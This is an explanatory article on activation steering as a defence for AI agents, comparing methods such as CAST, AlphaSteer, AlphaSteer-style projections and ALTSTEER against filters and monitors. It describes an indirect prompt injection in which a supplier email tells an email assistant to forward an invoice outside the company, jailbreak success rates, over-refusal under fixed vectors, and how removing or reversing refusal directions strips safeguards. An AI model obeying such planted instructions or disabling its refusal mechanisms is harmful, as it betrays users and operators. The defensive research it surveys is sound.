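# Activation steering as a way to keep safety behaviours active in AI agents

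## Background: agents, internal activations and what steering changes

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs. Before the model produces its next word, it turns the text so far into long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to these activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. It doesn't change the prompt or the model's weights (the parameters learned in training). Researchers have used it to shift a model's sentiment, honesty, tendency to flatter and readiness to refuse requests.

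Refusal matters more when a model works as an agent, with tools to read files, send messages or run code, because a program then carries out some of its output as commands. Developers train such models to refuse harmful requests, ignore instructions planted in retrieved text, ask before risky actions and stay within the scope the user authorised. These behaviours sometimes lapse, and steering might keep them active by changing the model's internal activations. The main questions are whether this works when the model uses tools over many steps, what makes it fail, and whether it works any better than monitoring the agent from outside and blocking actions it should not take.

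### An email assistant at work

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with an agent scaffold, the program that runs the model's tool calls and returns the results. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's mail. The scaffold sends the model a description of the available tools, followed by the user's request. The model generates some reasoning and then a tool call, a short structured string for fetching today's messages. The scaffold runs the call and appends the result, here the text of six emails, to the model's input. The model reasons again and either calls another tool or writes the summary. The loop repeats until the task is done or something stops it.

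One of the six emails, from a supplier, contains a sentence telling the assistant to forward the latest invoice to an address outside the company. The user never asked for that. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) illustrates a steering defence with a similar case, in which the undefended agent sends the attacker's email. The scaffold marks which text came from the user and which came from a tool, but the marks are just more text in the model's input, so the model must have learned to treat the two sources differently.

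Refusing means declining when the user asks for a message that impersonates the company's bank. Ignoring injected instructions means not acting on the supplier's sentence, though the assistant may mention it in the summary. An assistant that asks before risky actions stops for confirmation before it empties a folder, and one that stays in scope doesn't open the payroll mailbox even though the assistant's password would work. Refusal shows up mostly in what the assistant writes, while the other three behaviours show up in the tool calls it makes or withholds, so a finding about what a steered model writes may not apply to them.

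### Inside the model: layers, the residual stream and the cache

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes what the token is and its position in the text. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) summarises this process. Each token has its own residual stream, a running vector that each component of the model reads from and adds its result to, and the model uses the final vector to predict the next token.

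A layer holds two kinds of component. Attention lets a token take in information from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network then works on that token alone. With x for the residual stream at the start of a layer, the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) writes the update in two lines:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Both lines add to x without overwriting it. If an engineer adds a vector at layer 12, it therefore becomes one more term in the sum, and every later layer receives it. An activation is the list of numbers in this stream for one token at one layer. The list has 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL, a small model that *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) used for some of the first experiments.

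The model processes all the new input in one pass during prefill, then produces output token by token during decode. To avoid recomputing the whole history for each new token, the serving software keeps a key-value cache. This cache stores two vectors for every token at every layer, a key and a value, which the model computes from the residual stream. When the model processes a later token, attention compares that token with the stored keys to determine how much weight each earlier token gets, then takes in a weighted mix of the stored values.

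Agents use prefill and decode very unequally. *AgentServe* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical session as one long prefill, covering the tool descriptions and the user's request, followed by many smaller prefills that append tool results to the cached context. A short decode follows each of these, often producing only a function call. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports median histories of 77,000, 131,000 and 70,000 tokens in three collections of agent sessions, against median outputs of 228, 404 and 216 tokens per round. In each collection, the median history was more than 300 times as long as the median output.

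It therefore matters where the engineer makes the edit. If the engineer edits the supplier's email during prefill, the keys and values in the layers above the edit also change and stay in the cache. Every token the model generates afterwards uses the altered version when it attends to that email. Russinovich edits the tokens of tool results during prefill and never edits the generated tokens. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) adds its vector at every position after the user's prompt. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) steers both the prompt and the generated tokens. If an operator switches steering on halfway through a session, the earlier cache entries stay as they were unless the software recomputes them.

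Cheng and colleagues also traced how a refusal vector takes effect in three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. When they froze all the attention scores, which set how much each token draws on the others, steering lost only 8.83% of its performance. So the vector worked mainly by changing the content that attention carries between tokens, and hardly at all by changing where attention goes. They tested refusals of chat requests in small models, and the result might not hold when an agent uses tools.

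### How to make a steering vector

Suppose an engineer wants a direction for leaving planted instructions alone. The recipe starts from two sets of runs that are as alike as possible in everything else. In one set the model ignored an instruction inside an email, and in the other it obeyed. The engineer records the activation at a chosen layer and token in each run, averages each set, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a difference-in-means vector:

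difference = mean(ignored) − mean(obeyed)

Whatever the two sets have in common cancels. Whatever else separates them stays in. If the ignored instructions happened to sit in short emails and the obeyed ones in long emails, the vector is partly a direction for length, and nobody will notice by looking at it. Russinovich guards against this by centring the activations within groups that share the same sample and the same requested action, so that the topic of an email cannot leak into the direction. Panickssery and colleagues took a different precaution and used pairs of multiple-choice questions that were identical up to the answer letter at the end, averaging the differences over hundreds of pairs. (For matched pairs, the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages.)

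The method suits some behaviours better than others. For refusal, Cheng and colleagues needed 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, which existing datasets supply. There is no ready-made set of contrasting prompts for staying in scope, because whether an agent should open the payroll mailbox, for example, depends on the user.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the average over the ignored runs be (2, 1, 0) and the average over the obeyed runs (0, 1, 0). The difference is (2, 0, 0), so the two sets differ along the first coordinate only. Dividing by the vector's length, which is 2, gives the unit direction d = (1, 0, 0). Steering then replaces an activation h with

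h' = h + αd

where α is the dose, the strength of the push. Take a token in the supplier's email whose activation is (0.3, 0.8, 0.1). On the first coordinate it lies near 0, the average of the runs in which the model obeyed. At a dose of 1.5,

(0.3, 0.8, 0.1) + 1.5 × (1, 0, 0) = (1.8, 0.8, 0.1)

and the token now lies near 2, the average of the runs in which the model ignored the instruction. The other two coordinates have not moved. A negative dose pushes the opposite way.

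The sum is also longer than the vector it started from, at about 1.97 against 0.86. A common variant rescales it to the original length:

h' = ‖h‖ × (h + αd) / ‖h + αd‖

The double bars stand for length, and the result is roughly (0.79, 0.35, 0.04). It points in the same direction as (1.8, 0.8, 0.1), but has the length that later layers would have received without steering. Rescaling also shrinks everything else that the token carried, so the second coordinate drops from 0.8 to 0.35. Russinovich uses this form with a minus sign, because the direction in *CounterSteer* points towards following the injection.

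A steering dose is hard to interpret outside the setup it was used in. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) adds the raw difference vector without dividing it by its length, so a dose of 0.75 there would have the same effect as the 1.5 above. Russinovich measures doses in standard deviations of the activations along the direction. He settled on about 8 for one model and 12 for another, and warns that these figures can't be compared between models.

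Addition also ignores the activation's starting value, a weakness that *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out. A token already at 2.0 on the first coordinate moves to 3.5, well past the average the engineer was aiming for. Projection, another standard operation, removes the component along d entirely, so in the example the first coordinate becomes 0 whatever its starting value. That is the wrong end of the range here, but projection suits cases where the engineer wants to delete a property. Another way around the problem is gated steering, which applies the vector only when a test on the activations shows it is needed.

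Steering can succeed or fail depending on which prompt token the activations are read from. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tried to steer an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards 512 concepts, varying only which of the last few formatting tokens in the prompt supplied the activations. One token made about 75% of the "fear" concepts steerable and another about 10%, but for moods the second token did better, at about 99% against 73%. A single failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour resists steering, because the engineer may have read the activations from the wrong token.

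### Reading a property and changing it

The direction d can also be used in a probe, a small classifier that detects whether an activation has some property without changing it. The simplest probe for the email case multiplies the activation by d, entry by entry, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. A threshold of 1 would be halfway between the two averages. The supplier's token scores 0.3, on the same side of the threshold as the runs in which the model obeyed, and an operator could have that score trigger an alarm.

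After steering, the same token scores 1.8. The engineer set that score directly, so it is not evidence that the assistant will leave the invoice alone. Finding that out requires observing what the assistant does.

Probes are the older tool. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes 2016 to 2019 as their heyday, when researchers used them to test whether a layer's activations held syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length. They often did, but the survey advises caution in interpreting this, since a model can hold information that doesn't affect what it does next.

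Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) warn in *Representation Engineering* that a direction that is good for reading a concept may be no good for controlling it. They sort the evidence by how much it proves. A probe that predicts well shows a correlation. If pushing activations along the direction changes behaviour, that shows a causal effect. If removing the direction lowers performance, the direction is necessary for that performance, and restoring it shows whether it is enough to bring the behaviour back. Claims that steering keeps a safety behaviour active need at least evidence of a causal effect.

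A direction that distinguishes two kinds of content may not control how the model responds to them. Russinovich found two directions that cleanly separated attacks from ordinary content, yet altering them did not change the model's behaviour. For steering, *CounterSteer* prefers the difference in means to the weights of a trained probe, on the grounds that the weights mark where the two sets are easiest to tell apart, while the difference in means follows how the data shifts from one set to the other. Any large enough push will disturb a model somehow, so *What Does Activation Steering Control?* compares its vectors with random ones of the same length. A vector must have a larger effect than the random ones before that effect can be attributed to what the vector represents.

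### Early history, 2020 to 2023

Turner and colleagues trace activation steering to a 2020 system that used a separate classifier to shift a model's activations towards a wanted attribute, and to 2022 work that found each steering vector by a separate gradient descent search. Their method, activation addition, does not need this search. They ran a model on two short prompts, "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the difference to the model's activations in later runs. When they added a similar vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

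The work appeared as forum posts before it became a paper. *Activation Engineering*, an index page on LessWrong, the forum where much of the early discussion took place, lists the GPT-2-XL post under 13 May 2023. A post from six weeks earlier described a maze-solving agent that went to the top right of its maze when researchers added a "top-right" vector. Researchers had therefore steered an agent before the better-known language results came out, although that agent could only move through a maze.

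*Representation Engineering* followed in October 2023. It named the wider programme of reading and controlling internal representations, and applied it to honesty, power-seeking and harmlessness, among other things. In December, Panickssery and colleagues published contrastive activation addition, which replaced the single pair of prompts with a dataset of contrasting pairs, averaging out much of the noise. They tested seven behaviours, including refusal, in Llama 2 chat models. On 50 held-out questions about refusal, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the refusing answer an average probability of 0.78 without steering, 0.86 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, barely changed in the same model, going from 0.63 to 0.60 when they added the vector meant to increase it. Stronger steering made the open-ended text worse,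 so the team kept to a limited range of strengths.

These results come from older models, far weaker than those that now run agents. The tests by Turner's and Panickssery's teams also scored completions, multiple-choice answers and written replies, not actions. An email assistant that wrote a flawless summary would have done well on them even if it also forwarded an invoice it should not have.

### Where each defence acts in the email run

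The alternatives to steering sit at other points in the loop, mostly outside the model.

| Defence | What it does | Where it acts in the email run |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | A classifier that blocks text before the model reads it | Scans the six emails and withholds the supplier's message |
| Probe | A small classifier that reads a property from activations without changing them | Scores the supplier's email during prefill and raises an alarm |
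| Steering | A direction added to or subtracted from activations | Edits the email tokens during prefill, or the tokens the model generates afterwards |
| Output filter | A classifier that blocks text after the model writes it | Checks the summary before the user sees it, or the outgoing email before it leaves |
| External monitor | A separate system that reads the agent's messages, reasoning or actions and flags or stops them | Compares the call that would forward the invoice with the user's request, and stops it before the scaffold runs it |

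All of these methods except steering depend on a judgement about the case at hand. This is why Russinovich objects to detectors, which add a second model and a threshold and leave nothing else to stop an attack they miss. Steering that is always on involves no such judgement, so an attacker has none to manipulate, although the steering strength still limits what it can counteract. However, when a steered model leaves the invoice alone, the operator gets no sign that anyone attempted an attack, whereas a monitor's alarm gives them a record to check and learn from.

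These methods also differ in the access they require. Probes and steering both need white-box access, which means being able to read a model's activations and, for steering, edit them. Edits like those in *CounterSteer* also require the serving software to track which tokens came from a tool. A company that uses a closed model over the internet can add filters and a monitor on its own, but only the provider can steer the model.

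## The case for steering: holding a safety behaviour in place from inside the model

A model that complies with a cleverly worded harmful request will often refuse the same request in plain words. Supporters of steering argue that such a model has already learned to refuse, and that the clever wording kept it from doing so. If some direction in the activations controls refusal, an engineer can push the activations along that direction to restore the refusal without teaching the model anything new.

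Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, report figures that fit this account. They disguised 100 harmful questions with seven published kinds of jailbreak, meaning prompts written to get round a model's refusal training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, resisted 48% of the attacks. When the team added one refusal vector to its activations, it resisted all of them. The weights did not change, so the model already had the machinery to refuse. (The vector also made it refuse nearly all the harmless questions that merely sounded dangerous, and much of the later work tries to fix this.)

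Steering can also act before the model writes anything, because an edit during prefill changes the computation behind the first token. An output filter can only judge a sentence or a tool call after the model has written it. *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control* (Alagharu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why this might matter. The model in the paper opens each reply with a marker that signals either an answer or a refusal. For one harmless prompt that the model wrongly refused, raising the probability of the answer marker made the model produce it, but the model still refused. Steering the activations at every later token led to a proper answer. One prompt is weak evidence, but it suggests that the opening of a reply is easier to change than the behaviour behind it.

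Steering also adds little computation, because it takes only one extra sum at each steered layer and no second model. The usual alternative is more training, which Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, criticise as slow, limited by what the training data covers, and liable to damage unrelated skills. An operator can also change a vector's strength, or remove the vector, while the agent is in use. The advantage is smaller for anyone who runs several models, because each one needs its own vector and strength.

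The strongest argument for steering agents, which read a lot of text written by strangers, is Russinovich's objection to detectors, that an always-on edit involves no judgement an attacker could manipulate. This applies only to always-on steering. Most recent refusal methods steer selectively, because steering everything towards refusal does too much harm to ordinary replies. A selective method has to distinguish harmful text from harmless text, and an attacker could try to manipulate that judgement.

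### One refusal direction or many

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues identified a single direction in the residual stream that has become the standard target for refusal steering. Removing it stopped models from refusing harmful instructions, and amplifying it made them refuse harmless ones as well.

However, models also refuse for reasons other than harm, such as when a request lacks necessary details, exceeds their abilities or treats them as human. Hawasly and Boughorbel (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, studied eleven categories of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it, an open model from Google. For each category, they computed a difference-in-means direction from at least 32 prompts that called for refusal and as many benign ones. They then compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and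 0 for two at right angles. The directions for hate speech and for help with crime scored 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and for wrongly refused harmless prompts scored −0.06, which makes them nearly unrelated. Many pairs fell between 0.4 and 0.6.

At a strong dose, most of the eleven directions that Hawasly and Boughorbel tested had a similar effect, making the models refuse most prompts, whether harmful or benign. They used 200 single-turn prompts, half harmful and half benign, chosen so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each. Gemma refused 98% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 88% to 100% of the benign ones, whichever direction they used. Llama did much the same, with a few exceptions. The direction for incomplete requests, for example, made it refuse 65% of the harmful prompts and 70% of the benign ones.

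The model refused in different ways depending on the direction. The "humanizing" direction made it explain that it wasn't a person, the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and those for hate speech and crime produced moral judgements. Hawasly and Boughorbel explain the pattern using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation into a small number of more readable features. They found a core of features that many kinds of refusal share, and a long tail of features specific to particular styles or subjects. Steering along any of the directions seems to strengthen the core features.

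An imperfect steering direction is enough to make the model refuse more often, but steering did little to help it refuse the right prompts. With strong steering, accuracy on the 200 prompts stayed between 47.5% and 55%, compared with 50% without steering, because every gain on harmful prompts came with a similar loss on benign ones.

Removing a direction sometimes worked better than adding it. With the humanizing direction projected out, Llama refused none of the benign prompts and 64% of the harmful ones, for an accuracy of about 82%. The test set was built so that half the unsteered answers were wrong, so steering would improve accuracy much less on an ordinary mix of requests. Removing the direction for help with crime ended all refusals in Gemma, but Llama still refused 42% of harmful prompts. Llama apparently has other routes to refusal, and steering along one direction may not control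 all of them.

### Neurons, attention heads and experts

A direction summarises the combined activity of a whole layer. Researchers have also looked for the parts that produce it, hoping that steering a smaller part would give more precise control.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found a refusal feature that affects accuracy in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The model correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions, but accuracy fell to 48.1% when they put a sentence before each question saying that the user meant to do harm with the answer. They traced the fall to the attention heads that normally pick out the correct option, which attended less to that option when features that respond to harm interacted with the refusal feature. Subtracting the refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%.

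This result shows causal control in a larger system than the small open models that most steering papers use. The team stresses that it is a preliminary result about multiple-choice questions. They also turned the feature down, whereas keeping a safety behaviour active means turning it up, which may not work as cleanly.

Individual neurons are a smaller target still. Each neuron in a feed-forward network adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme published in November, therefore treats each neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons in open-weight models by looking at what makes each one fire and what it contributes to the output, without labelled examples. These neurons steered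 behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They also detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The usual objection is that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. In the companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) answer it by examining what a neuron outputs instead of what activates it. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If this holds for safety-related neurons, an engineer could check what a steering vector built from them contains before using it, which is hard to do when the vector is a difference in means.

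Mixture-of-experts models can also be steered through their routing. Such a model has many feed-forward networks in a layer, called experts, and routes each token through only a few of them. *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (Fayyaz, 2025) presents SteerMoE, a method that runs the model on paired inputs that bring out opposite behaviours, such as safe and unsafe replies, and compares how often each expert activates. In later runs, it switches on the experts linked to the wanted behaviour or switches off those linked to the unwanted one. Across six models and eleven benchmarks, this raised safety by up to 20%. Anyone who can edit the routing can also steer the model towards unsafe behaviour, which reduced safety by 41% in the results reported in the paper's conference version.

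### A fixed vector and its price

The simplest method, plain addition, uses the same refusal vector r and the same dose λ for every prompt. Sheng and colleagues tested it alongside several more selective methods on three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Besides the jailbreaks, they used XSTest, whose safe questions sound dangerous, and GSM8K, which contains school-level maths problems. All the tests were single-turn chats. The table gives percentages for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in that order.

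| Method | Jailbreaks resisted | Safe questions answered | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48 / 21 / 25 | 92 / 97 / 82 | 81 / 96 / 79 |
| Fixed refusal vector | 100 / 100 / 99 | 4 / 72 / 6 | 65 / 1 / 0 |
| Surgical | 83 / 80 / 42 | 62 / 72 / 88 | 80 / 66 / 68 |
| CAST | 81 / 67 / 73 | 90 / 94 / 76 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| AlphaSteer | 92 / 97 / 98 | 91 / 96 / 79 | 84 / 95 / 79 |

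The fixed vector resists nearly every attack, but it makes the model close to useless for ordinary work. An email assistant steered this way might well decline to summarise a message about a stolen credit card. The argument that attackers have nothing to fool applies fully to the fixed vector, because it is applied in the same way to every prompt.

Surgical is an example of vector calibration. It subtracts the part of the refusal vector associated with false refusals and applies the rest to every prompt, so it has no gate for an attacker to fool either. On Gemma, the model answered slightly more of the safe questions than before, but protection rose by only 17 points. On Llama, protection rose by 35 points, but the share of safe questions answered fell by 30 points. If refusal works like a single control, as Hawasly and Boughorbel argue, there may be no vector with a better trade-off between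 protection and answering safe questions.

### CAST: a vector behind a gate

Conditional activation steering, or CAST, leaves the vector alone and controls when it applies. Bruce Lee and colleagues introduced it in 2024. It needs two vectors: the refusal vector r, and a condition vector c that represents what harmful prompts have in common. While the model reads a prompt, the software measures how similar the activation at a chosen layer is to c and compares the score with a threshold θ:

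if similarity(h, c) > θ, then h' = h + λr; otherwise h' = h

The engineer picks the layer and threshold by trying many combinations on labelled prompts and keeping the one that best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran this search on Llama-3.1-8B in *ALTSTEER* and chose layer 13 and a threshold of 0.25.

In the table, CAST resists far more jailbreaks than the unsteered models and still answers most of the safe questions, but it solves no maths problems. Kwon and colleagues got almost the same result in their own runs: accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.6% to 0.4% on Llama and from 82.9% to 1.1% on Qwen. They plotted the scores and found many maths questions on the harmful side of the threshold.

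Both teams were testing a competitor to their own method, so neither had much reason to tune CAST until it worked. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the gate from the effect of the vector it controls. On Llama, CAST did worse at maths than the fixed vector that never switches off, which a faulty gate alone can't explain. Still, both teams found the same failure, and their explanation is plausible. The threshold separates the harmful and harmless prompts that the engineer collected, but it may misclassify other kinds of text, such as the server logs, spreadsheets and source code that an agent reads.

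### AlphaSteer: a push that vanishes on benign prompts

Sheng and colleagues wanted selective steering without a threshold. They replaced the fixed vector with one that the software computes afresh from each activation, using a matrix Δ:

h' = h + λΔh

Δh should be zero for benign activations, leaving them unchanged, and should equal the refusal vector r for malicious ones.

To meet the first demand, collect the activations of many benign prompts as the columns of a matrix H, and look for directions that none of them use. A direction u is unused if its dot product with every column is zero, that is, if Hᵀu = 0. H may have an enormous number of columns, so the team works with the smaller square matrix HHᵀ instead. This is safe because the two have the same unused directions. If HHᵀu = 0, then multiplying by uᵀ gives

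uᵀHHᵀu = ‖Hᵀu‖² = 0

and a vector of length zero is the zero vector, so Hᵀu = 0 as well. The eigenvectors of HHᵀ with eigenvalue zero are therefore exactly the directions wanted. Put them side by side in a matrix U and form P = UUᵀ. Multiplying an activation by P keeps the part of it that lies along the unused directions and deletes the rest. For any benign activation in the collection there is nothing to keep, so Ph = 0.

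AlphaSteer then sets Δ = MP, where M is a learned matrix. Because Ph = 0 for the collected benign activations, Δh = MPh = 0 for any M. M can therefore be chosen to meet the second demand. AlphaSteer fits it by least squares to bring MPh as close as possible to r for a set of malicious activations, with a penalty on large entries in M to prevent overfitting.

Suppose activations have three entries and benign ones always have 0 in the third. Then P keeps the third entry and deletes the other two. Let malicious activations have about 4 in the third entry, and let r be (2, 0, 0). The fitted matrix turns a third entry of 4 into a push of (2, 0, 0), so it works out as

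Δh = (0.5 × third entry, 0, 0)

Steering adds all of r for a malicious prompt and nothing for a benign one. For a new benign prompt whose activation has 0.2 in the third entry, it adds (0.1, 0, 0), which is a twentieth of r and probably makes no difference.

Real benign activations spread at least slightly in every direction, so Sheng and colleagues treat the smallest few per cent of the eigenvalues as zero, which makes the protection approximate. The edit's size is at most λ × ‖M‖ × ‖Ph‖, where ‖M‖ is the largest factor by which M can stretch a vector. The edit therefore stays small as long as the activations from new benign text have only small components in the directions that the collected benign activations hardly used.

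AlphaSteer worked very well in chat, resisting 92% to 98% of the jailbreaks. Average scores on four tests of ordinary usefulness went from 67.1 to 67.3 on Llama, 77.6 to 75.9 on Qwen and 63.8 to 62.4 on Gemma. Sheng and colleagues say they don't know whether it works on larger models or on models that reason at length before answering, and most agents now run on larger models that reason this way.

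AlphaSteer has no threshold, but it still separates benign from malicious text by the directions in which their activations lie. It barely steers a harmful prompt whose activation lies mostly in the directions that benign prompts use. Something like this may explain the method's weakest result. Against one of the seven attack types, AlphaSteer on Llama succeeded 63% of the time, while the fixed vector succeeded every time. All seven attacks predate AlphaSteer, so none of them tests what happens when an attacker tries to make a harmful prompt's activation resemble that of a benign one.

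Agents also raise the opposite problem. A harmless log file might have 2 in the third entry because the benign collection contains no log files, and it would then get half the push towards refusal. An engineer could add agent transcripts to the collection, but every new kind of benign text uses up more directions. The planted instruction in the supplier's email sits inside an otherwise ordinary message, and experiments would be needed to show how much of the instruction survives the projection.

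### Targets, caps and feedback

AlphaSteer adjusts the steering based on the kind of prompt, while another family of methods adjusts it based on how far the activation already lies along the steering direction.

Take the unit direction d = (1, 0, 0) from the email example, where runs that ignored the planted instruction averaged 2 on the first coordinate. An engineer can set 2 as a target and add only the shortfall:

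h' = h + (2 − h·d)d

A token at 0.3 gets a push of 1.7. A token already at 2 gets none, which avoids the overshoot of a fixed dose.

Activation capping is gentler because it corrects only coordinate values outside the range that the engineer has measured in well-behaved runs. If that range is 1.2 to 2.8, a token at 0.3 moves to 1.2, while tokens at 1.5 or 2.5 stay as they are. Capping can run all the time with little effect on ordinary text, and it doesn't require detecting harmful prompts. But it can't correct misbehaviour that leaves the coordinate inside its normal range. Its success therefore depends more on whether an agent's lapses produce unusual values along a known direction than on the exact limits.

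Skifstad and colleagues go further and treat the layers of the model as the steps of a process that a controller can guide. They use the linear quadratic regulator, a method that control engineers have relied on since the 1960s. A push at one layer passes through all the later ones, which may amplify it or wipe it out, so the method first estimates what each layer does to a small change:

change at layer k+1 ≈ A_k × (change at layer k) + u_k

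A_k is the layer's Jacobian, a table of how much each output entry moves when each input entry moves, and u_k is the push. The regulator looks for the pushes that minimise a total cost with two parts: the squared distance from the target at each layer and the squared size of each push. Working backwards from the last layer gives a fixed matrix K_k for every layer, and during a run the software applies

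u_k = (target_k − v_k·h_k) K_k v_k

where v_k is the unit steering direction at that layer. The bracket is the same shortfall as before. K_k reshapes the push to take account of what the later layers will do with it.

Computing the Jacobians for every new prompt would be far too slow, so the method calculates K_k once and reuses it. This is reasonable only if a layer behaves similarly on different inputs. In Gemma-2-2B, the similarity between Jacobians was about 0.8 in early and late layers (1 is a perfect match), but only around 0.5 in the middle layers, even for related prompts. The controller makes up for some of the resulting error by measuring the shortfall again at each layer.

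The tests covered eight models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, with limited runs on the largest. On a standard set of toxicity prompts, steering reduced the share of toxic continuations from 5.14% to 0.12% for Llama-3-8B and from 3.72% to 0.22% for Qwen2.5-32B. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, barely changed. Perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to another model, rose from 6.74 to 8.35 for Llama-3-8B. On questions that invite common misconceptions, steering raised Qwen2.5-32B's combined score for truthful and informative answers from 55.3 to 84.7, but its MMLU score fell from 82.8% to 75.4%.

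A simpler controller with the same targets reduced toxicity to 0.28% on Qwen2.5-32B, so nearly all the gain on that model came from measuring the activation rather than from the elaborate planning. The planning mattered more on Llama-3-8B, where toxicity was 0.12% with it and 0.66% with the simpler controller.

These are again single prompts with single replies, and they concern the tone and accuracy of text. The method's "feedback" also does less for agents than readers might expect. The controller corrects errors from layer to layer while the model processes one token, then starts again with the next. It has no information about which step of a task the agent has reached or whether the last tool call was a mistake.

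### Separate vectors for separate kinds of refusal

Alagharu and colleagues steer each kind of refusal with its own vector to try to avoid controlling all refusals together. They start from a version of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to begin each refusal with one of five markers, which label the request as incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported, humanizing or unsafe. For each category, they subtract the model's mean activation on benign prompts from its mean activation on prompts in that category, keep only the largest entries and scale the result to length 1.

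A probe at layer 18 classifies each prompt as harmful or harmless. The software steers the model towards refusal if the prompt is classified as harmful and away from refusal otherwise, using the vector for whichever refusal marker is currently most probable under the model. The method can therefore correct both compliance with harmful prompts and refusal of harmless ones, which a refusal vector with a fixed sign cannot do.

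Wrongful refusals of benign prompts from five test sets fell from 17.1% to 3.4% on average. Refusals of harmful prompts from nine sets rose from 65.2% to 79.4%. General benchmark scores stayed at 55.2%, changing by no more than a few hundredths of a point. All the safety tests were single-turn.

These gains look better than they are because they are measured against a weakened model. On harmful prompts with adversarial wording, that model refused 20.5% of the time before steering and 44.6% after, while the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct refused 77.4% without steering. The special training had lowered the refusal rate, and steering only partly restored it. The training also lowered general performance by about two points.

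The category directions seem to come from that training. When the team computed the same vectors in the base model, their cosine similarity with the trained model's vectors was at most 0.12. This weakens the claim that steering uses a behaviour that is already there. To test how well the result transfers, Alagharu and colleagues learned a single combination of the five vectors and applied it unchanged to two related models. Refusals of harmful prompts rose from 66.8% to 67.4% on Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 74.9% to 78.4% on a DeepSeek model with the same architecture.

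On the specially trained model, that single combination was almost as good as the separate vectors at increasing refusals of harmful requests (78.1% against 79.4%), which is about what one would expect if a single mechanism controls all kinds of refusal. The separate vectors were clearly better at preventing wrongful refusals (3.4% against 8.2%), so the categories do seem to help when steering the model away from refusing.

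### ALTSTEER: refusing and then helping

Most of these methods aim for a flat refusal, which often isn't what an agent should produce. When the supplier's email contains a planted instruction, the user wants the assistant to leave the invoice alone and still write the summary. Kwon and colleagues come closer with ALTSTEER, which steers a model to decline and then offer a safe alternative.

They build the refusal vector from harmful prompts only, subtracting the model's activations on prompts it complied with from those on prompts it refused. Both sets contain harmful content, so that content largely cancels out. They build a second vector from pairs of refusals to the same request, one with reasons and a safe suggestion and one without. They then remove this vector's component along the refusal vector so that the two can be adjusted separately.

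The doses change as the reply grows. With i for the number of tokens written so far and T for the maximum length of 512,

refusal dose = a(1 − √(i/T))

alternative dose = b(1 + √(i/T))

On Llama-3.1-8B, a is 1.5 and b is 1.0, so the reply begins with a strong push towards refusing. By token 128, the refusal dose has halved to 0.75 and the alternative dose has risen to 1.5. By token 512, the refusal dose is zero.

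In single-turn tests on four sets of harmful prompts, steering raised the share of Llama's replies that offered a safe alternative from 22.4% to 61.1%. Replies offering any alternative, safe or unsafe, became three times as common, and the unsafe share of them rose from 8.6% to 18.0%. As a result, unsafe alternatives went from about 2% of all replies to about 13%. Qwen2.5-7B already offered alternatives most of the time and did not improve, as its share of safe alternatives slipped from 84.3% to 83.1%. Kwon and colleagues accept that having a detector check the finished reply and a second pass rewrite it may give better answers where the operator has room for the extra generation.

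Steering barely affected ordinary performance. Llama answered 93.6% of the safe XSTest questions with and without it, and its GSM8K score fell from 74.6% to 74.3%. This is because a gate measures the cosine similarity between the prompt's last activation and the refusal vector at every layer, and switches steering on only if the average is above zero. On Llama, 96% of the prompts that triggered the gate were harmful. On Qwen, a version that used a single layer switched steering on for nearly every prompt.

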